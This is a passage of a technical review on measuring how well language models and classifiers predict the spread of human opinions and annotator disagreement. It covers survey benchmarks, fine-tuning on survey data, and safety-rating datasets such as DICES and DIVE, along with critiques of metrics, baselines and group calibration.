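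*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries. It uses Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. *CultureBank* (2024) follows the same procedure, asking a model how someone from a given country would respond, taking the next-token probabilities, and averaging one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance over questions and countries. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

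Researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's answer distribution. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the percentages a model states, because of Meister and colleagues' results. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, compares the model's internal likelihoods with survey answers, using Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance (based on differences between the square roots of probabilities). A poor score in a study that uses likelihoods could mean that the model is wrong about public opinion, or only that its token probabilities are too concentrated.

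Surveys have an advantage over most annotation datasets because they define the population they sample. *Mind the Gap* applies the survey's demographic weights to each response, so its target estimates the views of the public, not just those of the respondents.

### Do reasoning and post-training make models worse at predicting disagreement?

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues asked models to predict how annotators had divided on yes-or-no questions about hate speech, emotions and which chatbot answer was more helpful. They compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models, which they tested both with and without a written chain of thought. R1's training rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

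Stated percentages came closer to the vote shares than sampling in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, partly because the researchers sampled by asking ten times for the *most likely* human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority label all ten times, even if it predicted a 60/40 split. Sampling was therefore better at finding the majority label.

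The next table shows the average gap between the stated and actual share of "yes" votes when the prompt had no worked examples. Disputed items are those where the minority cast between a third and half of the votes.

| Dataset | Random items: direct answer | Random items: chain of thought | Random items: R1 | Disputed items: direct answer | Disputed items: chain of thought | Disputed items: R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
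| Chatbot answers | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.249 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.273 | 0.252 | 0.257 | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that R1-style training harms the prediction of disagreement, while a chain of thought helps ordinary chat models. The conclusion about chat models fits the table well. The conclusion about R1-style training holds for disputed items, where R1 was always worse than a chat model with a chain of thought, but on random items R1 was better on four of the five datasets.

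R1 would produce this pattern if its predictions were simply more confident, because confidence helps where people mostly agree and hurts where they split. On the disputed items, a constant answer of 50% would have an error of at most 0.167, lower than every average in the table. A model can therefore do well on these items by predicting cautiously, even if it can't tell which items are disputed.

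Ni and colleagues offer another explanation, based on reading 40 examples on which the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning models' responses focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them alike, while the chat models' responses took people's different backgrounds into account. Forcing the reasoning models to produce longer reasoning rarely made a significant difference.

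Small models trained on human votes often did better than any of these. The researchers trained two encoders, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict vote shares using squared error loss. At least one beat the best language model on random hate speech items and on all the emotion data. Both failed on random chatbot comparisons, where the correlation between their predicted variance and human variance was at most 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best language model.

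Ordinary chat training can also make token probabilities match human answers less closely. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports a Wasserstein distance from OpinionQA answers of 0.173 for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 0.308 for the chat version. The chat model often put most of its probability on one option letter, such as A. Preference training may contribute to this. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that it rewards decisive answers as much when annotators disagree as when they agree.

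### Fine-tuning on survey answers with SubPOP

Suh and colleagues also tried to correct the mismatch by training. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys, with the distribution of answers from each of 22 demographic groups. They fine-tuned four language models to match these distributions, using forward KL as the training loss, and evaluated them by Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey.

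| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 46%, but the scores in the table give a reduction of 32 to 40%. The 46% figure is probably the share of the gap between the model and a human baseline that fine-tuning closed.

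The gains are still large and extend to groups that were not in the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. The fine-tuned model's predictions also depended on the group named in the prompt. Unlike the base model's, its predictions for one level of education were closer to the answers of people with similar education than to those of people with very different education.

The choice of metric also matters for Modular Pluralism, another system in the comparison. Its error rate in predicting the most popular answer on OpinionQA was 55.6%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess.

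### How far apart are two groups of people?

A distance of 0.10 or 0.50 is hard to judge without knowing how much people's answers vary. Suh and colleagues estimated this by repeatedly resampling the survey's respondents and comparing each new sample with the original. The average distance was 0.031 on OpinionQA, so the fine-tuned models still had considerable room to improve.

The distance that resampling alone produces differs greatly between groups. It was 0.079 for Hindu respondents, who made up under 1% of respondents in one of the surveys, and 0.012 for White respondents. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.160 for Hindu respondents and 0.097 for White respondents. Part of its apparent inaccuracy for Hindus is therefore uncertainty about what Hindu Americans think.

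*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) compared human annotators with each other more directly. Trained student assistants had labelled excerpts from speeches as showing solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, both or neither. A finer scheme divided solidarity and anti-solidarity into four kinds each, making ten labels in all. The researchers randomly split the annotators into two groups ten times and measured the total variation distance between the groups' vote distributions.

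The researchers did the same for an ensemble of three open models, counting each model's label as a vote. Each single model, including GPT-5, had 100% on its chosen label. They also shuffled model predictions among the excerpts as another baseline.

| Comparison | Total variation, ten labels | Total variation, four labels |
|---|---|---|
| One group of annotators and another | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Model ensemble and annotators | 0.49 | 0.32 |
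| GPT-5 and annotators | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled predictions and annotators | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Relative to the human baseline, the ensemble did better with ten labels than with four, even though its raw distance from the annotators was larger (0.49 versus 0.32). With ten labels, it was only 0.04 further from the annotators than they were from each other, compared with 0.13 with four labels.

Because GPT-5 gave all its probability to one label, its distance is one minus the share of annotators who chose that label. That share averaged 43% on ten labels and 67% on four. The comparison puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage because only the ensemble could express disagreement. Asking GPT-5 for percentages might have produced a smaller distance.

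A model can also score better than the human baseline. Suppose 70% of people would choose one label and 30% another, and four annotators vote. If they are split into two pairs, the pairs differ by 0.33 on average. A model that predicts exactly 70/30 differs from the four votes by only 0.19 on average, because its prediction has no sampling noise. Even a model that always gives the popular label 100% differs by only 0.30. Matching the distance between small groups of people is therefore weaker evidence of a good prediction than it seems.

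Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. The ensemble's lower distance partly supports this, but spreading votes over several labels can lower the distance even when the spread is mostly unrelated to which excerpts people dispute. The models' errors also differed from human disagreement. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label nearly half the time. Annotators labeled 42% of "mixed" excerpts as mixed, compared with 27% for GPT-5.

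A smaller distance on individual excerpts did not produce better estimates of historical trends either. The ensemble's vote shares had a typical error of 0.077 when estimating the share of each of the four labels by decade, compared with 0.070 for GPT-5. The models labeled too many excerpts neutral, and averaging over excerpts doesn't remove a consistent bias. Correcting the ensemble with about a fifth of the human labels reduced its error to 0.042.

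Agreement rates also need a human baseline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with individual human coders, in studies where each text had three coders. In the more reliable studies, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The lower figure could be close to the best possible result, because if people split two to one on a text, even a model that gives the more common answer has only a 0.67 chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person.

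### Why these comparisons do not identify the effect of a loss

None of the comparisons between finished models shows what a particular training loss does. GPT-5 and the ensemble differ in data, size, training and how the researchers obtained their distributions. The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B share a starting point, but chat training changed both the examples and the objective. The R1 comparison is further complicated because four of its five reasoning models were trained to imitate R1's answers and did not go through R1's reinforcement learning.

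Knowing a language model's training loss would not be enough to explain how closely its answers match a human distribution. Language models first learn by predicting the next token of existing text with cross-entropy, which resembles training on one vote at a time. This moves their predictions towards the distribution of continuations in that text, which may differ greatly from the distribution of answers in a survey population. The training text may also include published survey results, in which case the percentages a model states could be partly memorized.

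Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss in a small experiment, which the main studies of ordered ratings did not do. They trained Llama-2-7B on 90% of OpinionQA, once with forward KL and once with Wasserstein-1, and tested each version on the rest. The two versions had similar Wasserstein distances, but the one trained with Wasserstein-1 had a higher KL divergence.

This favours forward KL, which did about as well as the other loss on that loss's metric and better on its own. But the experiment used only one model. Most of the survey groups also have enough respondents to make the few-vote bias of Wasserstein-1 small, so the experiment doesn't test the losses where theory predicts they differ most.

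Suh and colleagues also trained the same model on different targets. On OpinionQA, training on only the most popular answer gave a distance of 0.163, compared with 0.106 for the full distribution and 0.107 for repeated labelling with 100 examples per distribution. They argue that rounding does not fully explain the full distribution's advantage over repeated labelling, but rounding to 100 examples can shift a share by up to 0.005, which is more than the 0.001 difference between the two results.

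## Evidence from safety ratings and how to evaluate on them

Safety ratings are a demanding test for models of disagreement, because the minority view can matter most. If 80% of people find a chatbot's answer harmless and 20% find it dangerous, a developer may want to act on the minority's judgment. Most safety datasets have too few votes per item to measure such a minority, but some have many more and record who cast each vote.

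### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. In these conversations, testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 (104 without unreliable raters) |
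| Each rater saw | some of the conversations | all of them |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Expert safety labels | none | all conversations |

The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of the company's policies. Raters answer "yes" (unsafe), "no" or "unsure" to each. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, reproduces one item in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

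A rater's overall rating is "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. It is "unsure" if they gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the overall ratings are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

This rule turns a small error rate per question into a large one per conversation. A rater with an independent 2% chance of wrongly clicking "yes" on each question would rate 28% of safe conversations unsafe with 16 questions and 38% with 24. The rule also hides raters' doubt, since a single "yes" outweighs any number of "unsure" answers.

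In-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations in DICES-350. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A classifier trained on the majority labels would learn to label as safe many conversations that the experts consider unsafe. The experts may know the rules better or may just be stricter, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

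### Training on DICES votes

Kohli repeated the vote-count experiment on DICES-990, using a DeBERTa model with no earlier training on safety data. The model predicted two labels, safe and unsafe, and Kohli tested its predictions against all the votes on each conversation.

| Votes per conversation in training | Forward KL | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.645 |
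| 5 | 0.073 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.715 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.736 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.747 |
| 58 | 0.054 | 0.771 |

Three votes per conversation achieved 90% of the total improvement in KL, but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The first and last rows each come from a single training run.

Kohli did not compare these scores with that of a constant prediction, an obvious baseline when the majority called 83.5% of conversations unsafe. The constant's score depends on how much the share of unsafe votes varies between conversations. Suppose that share follows a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The majority would then call about 83% of conversations unsafe, much as in Kohli's data. A model that always predicted 65% would have a KL of about 0.05, as good as the model trained on 58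 votes.

If the average were 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the majority would call about the same proportion unsafe, but the best constant prediction would have a KL of 0.10, worse than every soft-label model in the table. Always predicting 50/50 would give a KL of 0.10 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, both much lower than the 0.323 from majority training. Most of the fall in KL could therefore come from reducing overconfidence, without the model learning anything about particular conversations.

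The entropy correlation is better evidence, because a constant prediction cannot correlate with anything. Its rise from 0.440 to 0.771 suggests that the model learned which conversations people dispute. However, Kohli calls the experiment exploratory and did not run the label-smoothing control that made the ChaosNLI result convincing.

The 83.5% figure is puzzling because DICES-350 comes from the same collection of conversations, and most of its ratings are safe. Both the larger number of questions in DICES-990 and the way Kohli reduced three possible ratings to two could raise the unsafe share. KL and entropy correlation would be the same even if the two labels were consistently swapped, so this doubt does not affect the comparison between models, but it would matter to anyone who used the model to decide which answers to block.

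### Hate speech with three votes per post

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares classifiers trained on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. Training on soft labels with forward KL and training on majority labels both gave 69.1% overall accuracy. On disputed posts, accuracy was 57.7% with soft labels and 57.9% with majority labels. A third model, which averaged separate outputs for each of 106 annotators, had 54.5% accuracy on disputed posts.

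Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can recover accuracy on these posts and that annotation has to change instead. But accuracy against a majority of three votes could hardly be much higher. Suppose a share p of people would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. When three votes split two to one, the probability that the majority is "hate speech" is

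3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p.

If p is 60%, a model that always picks the label most people prefer will agree with the recorded majority on only 60% of such posts. The two simpler models scored 59.5% and 60.5% on posts that split between hate speech and offensive, which could be close to the best possible. Scoring the models against the vote shares would have tested soft labels more fairly.

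Soft labels reduced the model's average confidence in its wrong predictions on these posts from 0.710 to 0.648. A model that had become less confident about everything would show the same drop, so this is weak evidence that it recognised disputed posts.

The study has better evidence about why people disagreed. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Highlights overlapped about as much between pairs who chose different labels as between pairs who agreed (0.586 and 0.568 on average, where 1 is identical). This suggests that annotators mostly read the posts alike but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

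Some developers already train safety classifiers on vote shares. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes Polish classifiers that learn to predict the percentage of annotators who chose each of five categories, such as hate or self-harm. But its evaluation counts a text as belonging to a category only if at least 60% of annotators chose it, while counting the model's prediction as positive at 50% or above. If 55% of annotators call a text hateful, a prediction of exactly 55% counts as a false positive. The evaluation also doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish a text that 40% of annotators consider hateful from one that nobody does.

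### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted votes to decide when a classifier should abstain. The classifier is a RoBERTa model trained on majority labels, and a second model estimates how people would vote. The system abstains if the two models' distributions are too far apart.

The researchers found no hate speech dataset with more than five votes per post, so they trained a small network for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts in two other datasets. They then combined these networks' predictions.

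If the system decided whether to abstain based on distance alone, it would answer when the classifier and the crowd were both split 50/50. Khurana and colleagues therefore added the entropy of the classifier's prediction to the distance, so the system also abstains when the classifier is unsure.

The table compares Crowd-Calibrator with the usual method, which abstains when the classifier's confidence is low. The score is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of items answered, so higher is better. Each row shows the best version of Crowd-Calibrator.

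| Test data | Confidence only | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |

Crowd-Calibrator did better on the three unfamiliar datasets, but not on hate speech from the classifier's own sources. The gains may come partly from extra data, because the annotator networks' training data included two hate speech collections that the classifier's did not. Khurana and colleagues also chose the annotators for each unfamiliar dataset based on results on that dataset, which favours their method.

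The choice of distance mattered little. On ChaosNLI, with entropy added, total variation scored 0.858, forward KL 0.854 and Jensen-Shannon 0.844. These scores come from only 312 test items.

For a safety team, the larger limitation is that an answer counts as correct when it matches the majority label. If 80% of people find a post harmless and the classifier predicts exactly that split, the system still answers "harmless" and overrides the other 20%, unless the prediction's entropy is too high. A team that wants to protect that minority could instead use the predicted split directly, sending a post to a reviewer whenever the predicted share of people who object is above some threshold.

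### How much do groups of raters differ?

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of images instead of text. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image that a model generated from it. They favoured pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Raters scored how harmful they found each image, and how harmful they expected others to find it, on a five-point scale with an "unsure" option.

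The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. If the only choices were "harmful" and "not harmful", with ties counted as half, 0.57 would correspond to a gap of 14 percentage points in how often the two groups chose "harmful". The differences were smaller when raters judged harm to others.

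Looking at raters' age and race together revealed more than looking at age alone. Rastogi and colleagues used an index from *GRASP* (2023), a framework for analysing disagreement between groups, that divides agreement within a group by that group's agreement with everyone else. The index was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole and 1.39 for the youngest Black raters.

Groups that differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, repeated this 100 times, and counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would not. Of the 450 images tagged as biased, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters passed. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image and the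 repeated draws mostly reuse the same ones. Shuffling the raters' group labels and recounting would show how many such images to expect if the groups did not differ.

Automated classifiers and the raters trained in safety policy often missed bias that the diverse pool of raters considered harmful. Two classifiers and the policy raters all judged 307 of the 450 bias images safe. But the comparison used only the pool's most common score for each image, so it does not test whether a classifier could predict the views of raters who disagreed with that score.

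*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) measured how much raters' personal traits explain their ratings. A hundred people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Prompt content explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. A rater's age, education and politics are therefore weak predictors of how they will rate a prompt.

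Records of individual annotators improve predictions more than group information alone. *Jury Learning* (2022) predicted each annotator's toxicity rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.61 when the model was given both the annotator's identity and group, substantially lower than when it was given only the group.

The choice of agreement measure can also change which group appears to agree most. In DICES-350, Latine raters agreed most when measured by a reliability coefficient that corrects for chance, but White raters did when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. If each rater in a group randomly says "safe" 90% of the time, the most popular answer gets about 90% of the votes, but the chance-corrected agreement is zero.

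### When 20% means 5% and 65%

Suppose raters judge 1,000 chatbot answers. Three quarters of the raters belong to a group in which 5% object to each answer, and one quarter to a group in which 65% do. The pooled share who object is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 65% = 20%, so a model trained on the pooled votes learns to predict 20% for every answer.

| Raters | Share who object | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
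| Larger group | 5% | 20% | 15 points too high |
| Smaller group | 65% | 20% | 45 points too low |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% | none |

The pooled calibration error and the forward KL from the pooled votes are both zero. The model would get the same scores if 20% of each group had objected. The majority label is "safe", although most of the smaller group disagrees. With five randomly chosen raters per answer, there is a 24% chance that none belongs to the smaller group.

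Scoring separate predictions for each group reveals the problem. If the model predicts 20% for everyone, the average squared error for a single vote is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it predicts 5% for one group and 65% for the other, the error falls to 0.75 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.2275 = 0.0925. The difference of 0.0675 is the variance between the groups, which a single prediction per answer cannot capture.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes a stricter test called multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. When the groups contain different items, a model can pass by predicting differently for each group.

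To match each group of raters, a model needs either one output per group or the rater's identity as an input. If the groups' rates are 5% and 65%, no single prediction can match both, and the one that minimizes the larger error, 35%, is off by 30 points for each. *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) notes more generally that a multicalibrated predictor may not exist when predictions can't depend on group membership.

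The gap in this example is deliberately extreme. The probability that a random member of the smaller group gives a more harmful rating than a random member of the larger group is 0.80, counting ties as half. The largest average difference that Rastogi and colleagues found between ethnic groups was a probability of 0.57.

### An evaluation, step by step

1. **Define the raters and the question.** Existing pools have very different compositions. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that White raters make up 20% of DIVE, 23% of DICES-990 and 68% of another dataset, PRISM. If the smaller group in the example made up half of the pool instead of a quarter, the pooled share would rise from 20% to 35% without anyone changing their mind. The instructions matter too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes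 real differences in values from unclear policies and from operational failures, such as rating an unsafe prompt when the task was to rate the answer. "Unsure" should remain a separate label. In DICES-350, the unsafe share is 33% if "unsure" counts as safe, about 35% if those ratings are dropped and 39% if they count as unsafe.

2. **Collect enough votes from each group.** One vote on each of many answers is efficient for an average score, but estimates for a group depend on how many votes that group casts. With 1,000 votes in the example, the smaller group casts about 250, which gives its average a margin of error of 6 percentage points if each vote comes from a different person. Results for individual answers need far more. Even DICES-350 has only 22 reliable Latine raters, so if half of them object to a conversation, the margin is 21 points. Recruiting equal numbers from each group and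 then weighting the results to match the population avoids the smallest samples. Borrowing votes from similar items can also help. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, grouped posts with similar votes and trained on each group's average. KL fell from 1.092 to 0.427 on one set of tweets with ten votes each, but only from 0.889 to 0.860 on posts rated for offensive intent, which had about three.

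3. **Hold out raters as well as answers.** All the raters in DICES-350 rated every conversation, so splitting only the conversations would put the same people's habits in both training and test data. Setting aside 30% of the conversations and 30% of the reliable raters leaves about 3,300 ratings in which both are new, or 9% of the total. This is enough for an average score but not for small groups, so a project that needs group results should recruit a separate test panel.

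4. **Report a strictly proper score and simple baselines.** The Brier score and log loss work for safe, unsafe and unsure, and squared cumulative distance suits a harm scale like DIVE's. Each should appear beside the score of a constant that predicts the average vote shares from the training data. A majority-label model with its temperature fitted to votes is another useful baseline, because it shows how much of the gain needs soft-label training. If the model makes predictions for each group, the score has to compare each vote with the prediction for that rater's group.

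5. **Test calibration near the decision threshold and by group.** If a system will flag answers with predicted objections above 20%, the most useful test compares predictions between, say, 15% and 25% with the actual votes, separately for each group of raters. It should also cover groups mentioned in the text. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found worse calibration on comments that mention identity groups. Two training methods meant to treat such comments more fairly gave 1.5 to 4.3% of the harmless ones a toxicity score above 0.99, while ordinary training gave none of them so high a score. A platform that automatically removes comments above 0.99 would delete these, although a measure of how well the models ranked comments had improved.

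6. **Compare the model with people.** The two baselines that Kostikova and colleagues used, a random split of the raters and shuffled model predictions, suit safety ratings too. Comparing one group's votes with another's then shows how much the groups differ beyond a random split. The model and the human sample should face the same held-out votes.

7. **Give confidence intervals that allow for repeated raters.** Treating 36,400 ratings as independent would make the results look far too precise when they come from 104 people. If people's overall rates of objection have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for 104 raters has a standard error of 2 points however many conversations they rate. For 22 raters it is 4.3 points. Resampling both raters and conversations accounts for this, and using the same resamples for two models gives an interval for the difference between them.

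A guarantee about rare failures needs a minimum number of cases. If a system fails on a share α of one kind of case, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases of that kind is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 cases with no failures. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of a surgical safety check on which experts disagree, applies the same formula to each category of case. Its test set had only 39 disputed videos, too few for that guarantee. The paper recommends that datasets keep individual votes, because consensus labels cannot support a separate guarantee for disputed cases.

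### Predicting objections and deciding what to allow

Whether a chatbot should give an answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on how many people will object. Suppose a system correctly predicts that 20% will object. If missing an objection is nine times as bad as a needless flag, the system should flag any answer with a predicted objection rate above 10%, including this one. If missing an objection is only a little over twice as bad, the threshold is about 30% and the system should not flag the answer, even though 65% of the smaller group object.

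A developer could instead flag an answer when objections exceed 30% in any group. This would protect the smaller group but also block more answers and give each group a near-veto. *Jury Learning* lets the developer choose how much weight each group's predicted ratings receive, but the developer can't derive those weights from the votes.

The number of objections is also a poor measure of severity. A crude joke may bother 40% of raters, while only 5% recognise that an answer contains dangerous medical advice. Whether a claim is misinformation depends more on the evidence than on how many raters believe it. A chatbot also shouldn't be stopped from describing a minority's religious practices just because most people object to them.

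*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) recommends deciding before collecting labels whether to survey people's views or to apply a rule. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own opinions, and soft labels record how those opinions divide. Prescriptive annotation asks all raters to apply the same rule, so disagreement points to mistakes or an unclear rule, and a corrected consensus label is the better target.

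A safety system can use both a model that predicts how different groups would react and a model that checks whether an answer breaks a written policy. The developer can then block clear breaches regardless of the predicted reactions, and send answers with many predicted objections to a reviewer. If the policy or the consequences of errors change, the developer can keep the predictions of people's reactions and change only the rule that acts on them.
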